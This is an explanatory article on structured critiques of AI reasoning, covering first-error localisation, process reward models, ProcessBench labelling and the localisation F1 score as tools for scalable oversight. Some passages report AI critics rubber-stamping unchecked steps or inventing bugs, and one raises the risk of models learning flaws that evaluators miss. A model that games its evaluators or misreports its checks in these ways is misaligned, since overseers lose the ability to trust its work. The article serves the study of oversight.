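# Step-by-step critique of AI reasoning: finding the first error, correcting it, and what this shows about oversight

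## What is a structured critique, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A structured critique is a language model's written check of a worked solution, in fixed parts. The model judges the solution's numbered steps in order until it finds a wrong one. It then states whether the whole solution is correct and where the first error is, and writes a new solution that keeps everything before the error and replaces the rest. The model that wrote the original solution is the solver, its written reasoning is the trace, and the model that reviews it is the critic, which can be the same model as the solver. Most of the research uses mathematics problems, because researchers can compare results with a known final answer, though some covers science, medicine and agent tasks.

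Researchers study these critiques mainly as a tool for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily or reliably check themselves.

### Judging work one could not have produced

Developers train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) points out that this depends on evaluation being faster and easier than doing the task, which it usually is. For example, someone who could not write a program can often still see that it crashes.

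A person who cannot follow an argument may rate it by how convincing it looks, and training then rewards answers that look convincing. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model could learn to give answers with systematic flaws of exactly the kind its evaluators tend to miss. The same problem arises when the judge is a weaker model.

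Mathematics now offers a large, current example. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a batch of AI-written research papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 of them on 372 open problems. About 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Within days, three proofs had been dropped and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Reading the results takes people much longer. In *The Mathocalypse*, posted a day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that almost none of the proofs were yet understood by any human. His post includes messages from Dana Moshkovitz,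 a complexity theorist who had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper that proves it unreadable without AI help, and had a model assemble two of its central claims from pieces scattered through the text.

That proof has a Lean certificate, so nobody has to check its steps by hand. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement the computer checked matches the original conjecture. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the certified results. For results without a certificate, and for nearly all reasoning outside mathematics, somebody or something has to check the argument itself for mistakes.

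Critique is one of several proposals for how to do that. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge, and prover-verifier games, in which a capable model must produce solutions that a less capable one can verify. Critique relies on the assumption that a specific problem is easier to check than to find. A reviewer who would never have spotted a bug can often confirm it once somebody points to the line. Saunders and colleagues concede that this will fail for some tasks, such as critiquing a plan to solve climate change, where the critique may depend on economic questions as hard to evaluate as the plan.

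### The three parts of a critique

A small example shows what a critic has to do. It comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, a collection of model-written solutions in which human experts marked the first error. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solver, a small open model called Qwen2-7B-Instruct, reasons as follows, with steps numbered from 0:

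- **Step 0.** Cosine repeats every 360°.
- **Step 1.** 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- **Step 2.** Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- **Step 3.** Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The solver answers n = 28, but the correct answer is 152. The mistake is in step 2, where the formula is off by a sign, since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. So cos 28° has the right magnitude (about 0.88) but the wrong sign. The error is easy to miss because the sentence before the formula is true. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which takes 208° to 152°.

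Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the definition of a critique in use here. The critic receives a problem and a solution with steps r₁, …, rₖ and a final answer. It returns a triple

c = (e, l, t).

The first part, e = [e₁, …, eₖ], is a list of comments, one for each step. The second, l = (y, j), is the conclusion, where y is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not, and j is the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if no step is wrong. The third, t, is the correction, a sequence of corrected steps with its own final answer. The critic stops commenting at the first error, so e is usually shorter than a flawed trace. The trained critic gets no reference solution (a known correct solution) to compare with, because nobody would have one for the tasks that motivate the work.

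For the cosine trace, a good critique in this form would run roughly like this:

- **e:** Step 0 is right. Step 1 is right, since 568 − 360 = 208. Step 2 is wrong, because cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ; at θ = 0 the solver's formula would make 1 equal to −1.
- **l:** (0, 2). The solution is incorrect and the first error is at step 2.
- **t:** Keep steps 0 and 1. Then cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°, so n = 152.

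The value y is the verdict, and naming j is called error localisation. In a consistent critique, j determines y, so the verdict alone carries much less information than the location.

Another common way to check reasoning step by step is to use a process reward model (PRM), which is trained on step labels and returns a correct/incorrect label or a number for each step, with no explanation. On the cosine trace, a PRM might return 0.97, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20. Zheng and colleagues locate the error by setting a threshold and taking the first step that scores below it, which here would again be step 2. So a PRM can supply j, but not the comments in e or the correction t.

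A critic can reason at length before it commits to a judgement, and Zheng and colleagues think this is why general models prompted as critics outperformed most of the PRMs they tested. Written reasons are also easier to check, which bears more directly on oversight. A person who sees "step 2: 0.10" has to trust the score or redo the work, but one who reads that the formula fails at θ = 0 can check the claim in a few seconds. The drawback is that a critic can also write a fluent but false reason, and so mislead a reviewer into abandoning a correct judgement in a way that a bare number probably cannot.

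### Where the idea came from

Most of the ingredients were already present in two OpenAI papers, neither of which used numbered steps.

Saunders and colleagues had a model write a short summary of a passage in answer to a question about one aspect of it, and a critique then had to point out a flaw in the summary. In one example, the summary set the story in a medieval kingdom when it takes place in a video game. They trained each model to imitate human examples of answering, judging whether an answer has any flaw, writing a critique, judging whether a critique is helpful, and rewriting the answer in light of one. Training one model on all these tasks was meant to make any information it has about mistakes in its answers available when it writes critiques.

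The main experiment tested whether the critiques help people find flaws. Paid labellers wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary, some unaided and some with eight model-written critiques on screen. The summaries came from the model, from people answering honestly, and from people the researchers had asked to include a hard-to-detect flaw. Assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, unassisted labellers found something to criticise in 54% of cases and assisted labellers in 78%.

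The deliberately misleading summaries made it possible to check whether labellers were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, because the people who wrote those summaries knew what the flaw was. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The writers also judged the other complaints about their summaries, and considered 71% of the assisted ones and 73% of the unassisted ones valid. So the extra complaints were about as sound as the usual ones, although most of them concerned minor flaws. The task was also fairly easy for people, taking them up to about ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that is too hard for reviewers to judge on their own.

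The results on scale were mildly encouraging. Across five models of increasing capability, the stronger ones wrote summaries that were harder to criticise but were also better at criticising their own summaries. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to treat this as a fundamental trend, and they did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning on both tasks.

The part of the paper that matters most for structured critiques is a comparison of three abilities: generating an answer (G), discriminating good answers from bad (D), and critiquing (C). To put them on one scale, the researchers measured the quality of the answers that each ability could deliver:

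- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the quality after the model samples two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- C is the quality after the model writes a critique of each of the two answers, a person judges how serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious one is kept.

If D exceeds C, the model can tell that an answer is bad more often than it can explain the problem to a person. In the notation above, D requires only a y, while C also requires a convincing e to support it.

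On summaries, D exceeded C by about the same margin at every model size. The same held for a logic task, finding an assignment that satisfies a set of clauses. On six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, C exceeded D. Saunders and colleagues took the results on summaries to suggest that even large models have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques. But they cautioned that a discriminator might mark an answer down because its style resembles a careless labeller's, without detecting any flaw in it, so part of the gap may not reflect knowledge of errors.

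In an early form of the correction task, models rewrote their summaries. Larger models improved theirs when given a critique, but this worked better than simply asking for a better answer only when the model first sampled several critiques and picked the best. With equal numbers of samples, rewriting without a critique may have worked better.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues moved to computer code and reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that read a question and an answer and wrote comments on the answer. Each comment was attached to a quoted passage, which is already a loose kind of localisation.

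To get training data with known errors, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT against it. The inserted bugs gave contractors a known error to check critiques against. Without one, they often could not tell whether an obscure complaint was right or whether a critique had missed something important. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

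Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases when the code had naturally occurring errors, and in over 80% when the bugs had been inserted. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' weaker performance mostly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. They roughly extrapolated that a larger model not trained to critique would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to match CriticGPT.

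They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples, most of them unrelated to code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic raised a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors did so 6% of the time. The two rates cover different sets of answers, since the 24% includes only those the critic had flagged. The comparison therefore shows that the critic is good at picking out answers that deserve a second look, but not how much the written critique helped the second contractor.

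CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, and critics that caught more real bugs also tended to invent more. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors alone and made fewer false claims than the model alone, so the combination did better than the critic by itself at either setting. However, the inserted bugs differed from natural ones, and the code was short. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines with no single location. They also did not test whether training a model on critic-assisted ratings makes it better, which is the purpose of oversight.

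### Finding the error and understanding it

Numbered steps and known answers let us test a critic on more than a preference vote can measure. The critic must give the correct step number j for the error, then show that it understands the error by correctly explaining why the step is wrong and what it should have been.

A critique can reach the right verdict with a poor analysis. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people assess critiques from an earlier benchmark that scored only the verdict. The verdict was right for 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all critiques combined a right verdict with a poor analysis. That is nearly a third of the critiques the benchmark would have passed. For example, a critic can solve the cosine problem itself, get 152, notice that the trace ends at 28, and correctly declare the solution wrong (y = 0) after approving every step. Approving wrong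 steps without checking them is called rubber-stamping, and a score based only on the verdict would not detect it here. Tang and colleagues respond with closed-loop evaluation, which scores a critique by whether the correction made from it reaches the right answer.

Locating the step is a harder test, but a critic can pass it with an understanding that is only partly right. Zheng and colleagues reproduce a critique of the cosine trace by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. It accepts steps 0 and 1, hesitates over step 2, goes through several identities, and then tries θ = 30°, where the solver's formula would make √3/2 equal to −√3/2. It correctly concludes that the first error is at step 2 and gives the right formula for cos(180° − θ). But it also describes cos θ = cos(360° − θ) as a symmetry about 360°, when it is the symmetry about 180° that the solver misstated. The benchmark requires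 only the index of the first error, so the critique includes no correction that would show whether the model could have got from 208° to 152°.

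## How is such a critique written, and why does it stop at the first error?

Researchers mostly get critiques in this form by asking a model for them in a carefully worded prompt. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-CoT*, give a full set of such prompts, which they used to have GPT-4-Turbo write example critiques for training another model. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) Their rules for the critic are roughly these:

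- Reason about a step before giving a judgement on it.
- Judge one step at a time, and never write anything like "Step 4 through 6".
- End each judgement with a fixed sentence that calls the step correct or incorrect. "Partially correct" is not an option.
- Stop at the first mistake.
- Write corrected steps from that point onwards, ending with a final answer.

Applied to the flawed solution of cos n° = cos 568° from ProcessBench, and with the error's index stated at the end, these rules give a complete critique like this:

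> **Step 0.** The step states that adding any multiple of 360° leaves the cosine unchanged. This is true because cosine has a period of 360°. Step 0 is correct.
>
> **Step 1.** Subtracting one full period gives 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°. Step 1 is correct.
>
> **Step 2.** The step replaces cos 208° with cos(180° − 208°) = cos(−28°). But cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos(−28°) is about +0.88, so the formula lacks a minus sign. Step 2 is incorrect.
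>
> **Verdict.** The solution is incorrect, and the first error is in Step 2.
>
> **Correction.** Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(360° − θ) and cos 208° = cos 152°. Step 3: Between 0° and 180° cosine takes each value only once, so n = 152.

The solver's own step 3 gets no comment at all.

Most of these rules make it harder for a critic to approve steps without checking them. Given a long solution, it could otherwise write that steps 7 to 24 look fine. The ban on "partially correct" forces the critic to decide, and the fixed sentence lets a program extract that decision. Reasoning first also seems to help, since Zheng, Lou and colleagues got less accurate critics when they trained them to give only labels. But no format can guarantee that a critic actually checks the steps. In one of their published examples, about the eighth term of a geometric sequence, the critic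 assesses two steps by copying the solver's formula and adding "This is correct."

### An index, a quotation or a correction

In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues require much less. They prompt the critic to go through the solution step by step, but score only its final answer, the index of the first error or −1, which a program can compare directly with the experts' label. (In Critic-CoT's notation, confusingly, −1 is the label of a *wrong* step.)

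*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt called First Error Finder, one of 12 that an automated search produced to help an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, find errors in competition proofs. The critic reads from the beginning, stops at the first step that is wrong or makes an unjustified leap, quotes it briefly, explains the problem and gives a verdict. The proofs are written in ordinary prose, so quoting a step is a natural way to show where the error is.

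Quotations are harder to score than numbers, so Naik and colleagues needed an extra model query to decide whether each complaint matched the annotated error. The model GPT-5 Mini wrote the annotations using a correct proof and a marking scheme, and the researchers checked 15 of them by hand.

| Prompt | Judgement of each step | Location | Reference solution shown to the critic | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
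| Critic-CoT, for writing training data | Required, in a fixed sentence | The step labelled incorrect | Only for flawed solutions to harder problems | Required, from the wrong step |
| ProcessBench | Requested but not scored | Index, or −1 | No | None |
| First Error Finder | The critic checks each step but need not report on it | Short quotation | No | None |

Only the Critic-CoT prompt produces all the parts of a structured critique. After training their critic, Zheng, Lou and colleagues use one prompt to produce the critique and another to produce the correction from the problem, the original attempt and the comment on the wrong step. They leave out the comments on earlier steps because explaining why those steps are right may not help.

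### Dividing the trace into steps

An index can identify a step only if the solution has clear step boundaries. The simplest method is to have the solver mark them. Zheng, Lou and colleagues told the solver to label its steps, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their solver to start each step on a new line.

The ProcessBench solutions came from twelve models that divided their text into paragraphs differently. Some models used so many blank lines that the resulting fragments were too short to be complete steps, while others put several deductions in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed every line break and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model, to insert new ones without changing the text. It still changed the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

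The label depends on how finely the trace is divided into steps. Step 2 of the cosine trace contains a true sentence about symmetry, then the false formula, then the calculation that uses it. If the true sentence were its own step, the first error would move to step 3, and a critic that answered "2" would be wrong even though the mathematics hadn't changed. When the steps are very coarse, a reader learns little more from the location of the error than from the verdict.

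In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) divide solutions by length rather than meaning. They aim for about 16 pieces per solution and treat any run of consecutive text as a step. They suspect that training a process reward model doesn't require meaningful divisions, because the model only has to output scores. That may be right, but dividing by length would work badly for a written critique, because a step could end halfway through an equation and the critic couldn't explain what was wrong with it.

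### Reference solutions and the meaning of "error"

Researchers disagree about whether the person or model doing the labelling should see a correct solution. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the right final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. Zheng and colleagues showed worked solutions to the experts who labelled ProcessBench, because even people with doctoral-level mathematics had hesitated over competition problems when they weren't sure of the correct approach. This hesitation had made the labels slower and worse.

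In Critic-CoT, GPT-4-Turbo critiqued solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, without help. For flawed solutions to MATH, a harder set of high-school competition problems, Zheng, Lou and colleagues gave it the reference solution and a hint that there might be a mistake, which saved many failed attempts. They then had the model delete phrases such as "According to the reference", because the trained critic would have no reference to consult. The edited critique reads as if its writer had worked everything out unaided. A model trained on such text could learn to assert things it cannot establish, although I know of no direct test of this in their work.

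Definitions of an error also vary. In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts only if it affects whether the solution is valid. The labelling prompt in *VersaPRM* (2025) is much broader, and asks the model for the earliest "bad" step, which can be merely off-topic or hard to verify. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier trained on labels that mark the first step without adequate justification, whether or not the step is true, so it should flag some ProcessBench solutions earlier than the experts did. Across three successive checkpoints of one training run, the number of flags placed too early rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The researchers think the difference in convention explains most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested this, and a verifier that increasingly flagged adequately justified steps would produce the same pattern.

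### Why stop there?

The critique stops at the first error mainly because "correct" becomes ambiguous after it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that finds x = 2 when x should be 3. Later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong value. The cosine trace has the same problem at step 3, which correctly states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°. A labeller who checks only that line will accept it, but one who checks whether the solution is right so far will reject it.

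It is defensible either to count every step after an error as wrong or to judge each one separately. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) counts them all as wrong but treats this as a convention, since a later step need not depend on everything before it. Labellers who stop at the first error don't have to decide how to label the later steps.

Stopping at the first error also saves work, because the labeller can skip the remaining steps. Flawed solutions to the Olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench average almost nine steps, and many have their first error between steps 1 and 5, so the saving is substantial. The labeller still has to read sound solutions to the end.

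Finally, the first error is an obvious place to start the correction. If the critic has located it properly, all the earlier steps are sound and can stay. Building on those steps also partially tests the location, because a critic that places the error too late will keep the real mistake and probably get the wrong answer again. A critic that starts afresh can ignore its own critique, so its answer doesn't provide the same test. But keeping the old steps also means keeping the solver's approach, even when it is clumsy or can't solve the problem.

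### How people labelled first errors

First-error labels became standard through a debate about how to train models to reason. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on whether its final answer is right, while process supervision gives feedback on the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

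Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A major mistake was an incorrect statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers then labelled every step before it correct, and that step and every later one incorrect. Each label therefore describes the whole solution up to and including that step, and one answer from an annotator is enough to label every step. The 1,560 annotated solutions gave 9,856 step labels.

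The two kinds of supervision led to similar rates of wrong final answers but different rates of reasoning errors. Among solutions with the right answer, the best system trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers made a reasoning error in 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based system. These figures are noisy because raters disagreed about what counted as an error. The 12.4% is an average across raters, and it would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree on an error and 22.8% if one were enough.

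Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, the harder MATH problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for steps that were technically valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading, and it let the researchers decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as positive or negative.

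At first the labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point, and wrote their own if all the alternatives were bad. This was slow, and the solutions often went on without making progress. For roughly 95% of the dataset, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and ended the task at the first step labelled negative. They mostly chose solutions that had the wrong final answer but that their current PRM rated highly, since the PRM must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly.

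Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error to keep the comparison between outcome and process supervision simple. For a correct solution, both methods provide the same information, that every step is right. For a flawed solution, both show that there is a mistake, and process supervision also shows where the first one is. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. Lightman and colleagues also argue that the two methods take similar human effort. When nobody can look up the final answer, a person has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so marking where it is takes little extra work.

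Even so, their main experiment was not a fair comparison, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome model was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, and the PRM was trained on a much smaller set chosen to be deceptive. So they ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM instead of human labellers to judge the same solutions by outcome and by process. Process supervision produced the better reward model at every dataset size. This is good evidence that the location of the first error is useful for training a reward model, at least when the labels come from a capable model and the problems are mathematical.

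### Labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotator with a sampling procedure. They define a good step as one from which a solver can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they have a model called the completer continue the solution from the end of that step N times, and they compare each answer with the known one. The "hard" label is 1 if any of the N answers is right and 0 otherwise. The "soft" label is the fraction that are right.

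Continuing from every step takes a lot of computing. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that labelling nearly a million steps this way, with eight continuations each, took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 80 seconds of processor time per step.

Luo and colleagues reduced the cost with a method called OmegaPRM, which uses the fact that only the first error matters. It tests the middle of a flawed solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, the first half is presumably sound and the error lies in the second half. If none succeeds, the error is probably in the first half. The method then splits the remaining half in the same way. Suppose a solution has 16 steps, numbered 0 to 15, with the first error at step 6, and the completer makes eight attempts per test:

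| Test | Steps given to the completer | Right answers out of 8 (invented) | Where the error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7 | 0 | 0–7 |
| 2 | 0–3 | 5 | 4–7 |
| 3 | 0–5 | 3 | 6–7 |
| 4 | 0–6 | 0 | 6 |

Four tests of eight continuations each require 32 continuations, while testing after each of the 16 steps requires 128. For M steps and k continuations per test, the number of continuations grows with k log M instead of kM. Luo and colleagues also store the continuations in a tree and search them for errors in turn. With the same computing budget, they collected 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from the step-by-step method. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) refines the search by choosing its starting point based on the problem's difficulty, which correlates strongly with the position of the first error.

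These labels can be wrong in two ways. A weak completer may fail from a sound beginning. If it has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, all eight attempts fail about 17% of the time. It may also reach the right answer from a flawed beginning, by luck or by fixing the mistake. If the chance of that is 5% per attempt, at least one of eight succeeds about 34% of the time. More attempts make the first kind of labeling error less likely and the second more likely. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that their hard labels were 86% accurate with four attempts per step and less accurate with more, which they attribute to false positives.

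In a binary search, one such mistake can put the label far from the true error. If a single continuation succeeds by luck in test 1 above, the search moves to steps 8–15 and never returns to the earlier steps. If every later test then fails, as it should, the search labels step 8 as the first error.

A deeper problem is that a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was right. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, experts found errors in 51.8% of the solutions with correct final answers. Zheng and colleagues argue that this could invalidate many continuation-based labels on hard problems. Different completers can also give the same step different labels, even though the step's correctness doesn't depend on the completer.

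Later comparisons mostly support these worries. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares PRMs trained on three kinds of labels. On ProcessBench, human labels gave the best results with the least data, a model's direct judgements came next, and continuation-based labels did worst despite having the most data. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that continuation-based labels deviate significantly from human ones regardless of the completer's ability or the number of samples. The error rate may be tolerable in some settings. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on writing software tests, people corrected 46 of 450 step labels, about 10%.

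### What stopping leaves out

A critique that ends at the first error leaves out any later, unrelated mistakes. If the cosine solver had also made an arithmetic slip in step 3, the critique above would be identical. This matters less for producing a right answer, because the correction replaces everything after the error. Zheng, Lou and colleagues also have the critic check each corrected solution again, for up to eight rounds, so it has another chance to catch a mistake that recurs. But someone who wants to know how reliable a solver is would also want to know how many mistakes it made.

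Stopping at the first error also makes false alarms more harmful. Zheng, Lou and colleagues present one such critique as a success. The problem is to find the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. Such a sum is always a multiple of 3, and in step 3 the solver correctly concludes that the number being cubed must also be a multiple of 3. In step 4 it wrongly takes the smallest such number to be 6, overlooking 3. The critic rejects step 3 for a false reason and stops, so it never examines the mistake in step 4. Its correction still reaches the right answer, 27.

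The index also doesn't show how serious the error is. A missing minus sign and a hopeless strategy can both appear as "2", although the first needs one changed line and the second needs a new solution. A written explanation can make this difference clear, but a score based on the index doesn't reflect it.

Critiques in other fields sometimes need to record more than the first error. *BioPRM* (2026) covers laboratory protocols, where a wrong reagent in one step and a wrong temperature in another can be separate problems that both need fixing. Its labels can mark several steps as wrong, each with a type of error such as the action, the object or a parameter, and an early error does not automatically make the later steps wrong. This works partly because each protocol step names a concrete operation, which a checker can often assess without looking at the other steps. In a mathematical derivation,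 most lines use the results of earlier ones, so labelling every error would bring back the ambiguity that stopping at the first error avoids.

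## How is a located error scored?

Scoring is easy once somebody has established which step of a trace contains the first error, because researchers only need to check whether the critic named the same step. Establishing that step is harder because people with strong mathematical training often disagree about it, and the scores depend on how researchers handle that disagreement.

### Building the answer key

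ProcessBench, the source of the cosine trace, contains 3,400 traces. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems from GSM8K, MATH, and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They then picked 200 solutions with right final answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each kind for each of the other three sets.

The doctoral-level annotators had all passed an entry exam, and three of them labelled each trace with access to a reference solution. If their labels differed, a fourth annotator joined, and then a fifth if necessary, until three labels matched. Zheng and colleagues discarded any trace on which no three of the five agreed. They also discarded the few traces (under 1%) in which the final answer was wrong but the annotators could find no error. In all, they discarded about 30% of the traces.

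| Problem set | Flawed traces | Sound traces | First three annotators agree, flawed traces | First three annotators agree, sound traces | Right-answer traces with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The agreement figures cover only the traces that were kept, so agreement on the original pool was lower. For 26.6% of the flawed Omni-MATH traces, the label needed all five expert annotators, two of whom chose something else. Some of these labels are presumably wrong, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If one flawed trace in ten had the wrong step marked, a critic that found every true first error would match only 90% of the labels.

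Discarding the traces on which experts with a reference solution could not agree probably biases scores in the other direction, because it leaves the benchmark with the clearer cases. A critic checking Olympiad-level work in practice would also face the unclear ones.

Annotators probably disagree mostly about where the error is, not whether there is one. In a small pilot in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators labelled 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. They were within one step of each other 64% of the time.

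### Right answers with wrong steps

The last column of the table shows the main reason to label steps. Of the 1,700 traces in ProcessBench that reach the right answer, 521 contain a wrong step. A checker that looked only at final answers would pass those 521, missing nearly a quarter of the benchmark's 2,221 flawed traces.

In the cosine trace, after wrongly writing cos 208° = cos(−28°), the solver could have made a second sign error and written cos(−28°) = −cos 28° = cos 152°. The two errors would cancel, and the solver would give the correct answer, 152. A solver can also guess the answer or remember it from training. Training that rewards only final answers would reward all of these solutions in full.

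The solvers in ProcessBench date from 2024, so the exact shares are out of date, but newer models have the same problem. Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. That figure is fairly uncertain, since the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24. The study also defined errors more narrowly than ProcessBench does, and did not count plausible claims that lacked enough justification.

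### Localisation F1

Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies for each problem set. Error accuracy, E, is the share of flawed traces for which the critic gives the exact index of the first error. Correct accuracy, C, is the share of sound traces for which it answers −1. The main score, localisation F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2EC / (E + C).

The harmonic mean is always less than twice the smaller of two unequal values, so a critic can't make up for a very low accuracy on flawed traces by doing well on sound ones. Here are three hypothetical critics on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench:

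| Critic | Sound traces passed | First errors located | Localisation F1 | Plain average of C and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 193 of 193 (100%) | 0 of 207 (0%) | 0 | 50.0 |
| Lenient | 190 of 193 (98.45%) | 95 of 207 (45.89%) | 62.6 | 72.2 |
| Strict | 182 of 193 (94.30%) | 141 of 207 (68.12%) | 79.1 | 81.2 |

For the lenient critic, the calculation is 2 × 98.45 × 45.89 / (98.45 + 45.89) = 62.6.

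The name "F1" is a little confusing here, because it usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *CriticBench* (2024) scores critics with this usual F1. Precision is the share of solutions the critic calls wrong that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that it calls wrong. Neither depends on where the critic places the error. Precision also depends on what share of the test solutions are wrong. A critic that calls every solution wrong gets a usual F1 of 67 if half of them are wrong, and 95 if nine-tenths are. Its localisation F1 is 0 in both cases, because it accepts none of the error-free solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of recent Olympiad problems, uses the same formula as ProcessBench but calls it "Balanced F1" to avoid the confusion.

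### False alarms when most traces are sound

Localisation F1 is a poor guide to how a critic would perform on a solver that is nearly always right, because neither E nor C depends on the proportion of flawed traces. Suppose a solver writes 10,000 traces and 2% of them are flawed. At the accuracies in the table, the lenient critic would locate about 92 of the 200 errors and raise about 150 false alarms. The strict critic would locate about 136 errors and raise about 560 false alarms. It finds 44 more errors, but somebody has to re-examine roughly 400 more sound traces. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a missed error is and how scarce reviewers are, but the strict critic's F1 is 16.5 points higher regardless.

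The formula in effect determines how heavily false alarms count. For small changes, a one-point gain in error accuracy raises the score (C/E)² times as much as a one-point gain in correct accuracy. For the lenient critic this ratio is about 4.6, so it could lose four points of correct accuracy for each point of error accuracy gained and still improve its score slightly. I see no reason to expect this weighting to match how much each kind of mistake matters in any particular use, so it helps when researchers publish E and C separately.

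### From PRM scores to a location

With a process reward model, researchers can adjust this trade-off directly by moving the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. The scores imagined earlier for the cosine trace were 0.97, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20, so any threshold between 0.10 and 0.95 correctly locates the error at step 2. A threshold of 0.96 would place the error at step 1, and at 0.05 no step would be marked wrong.

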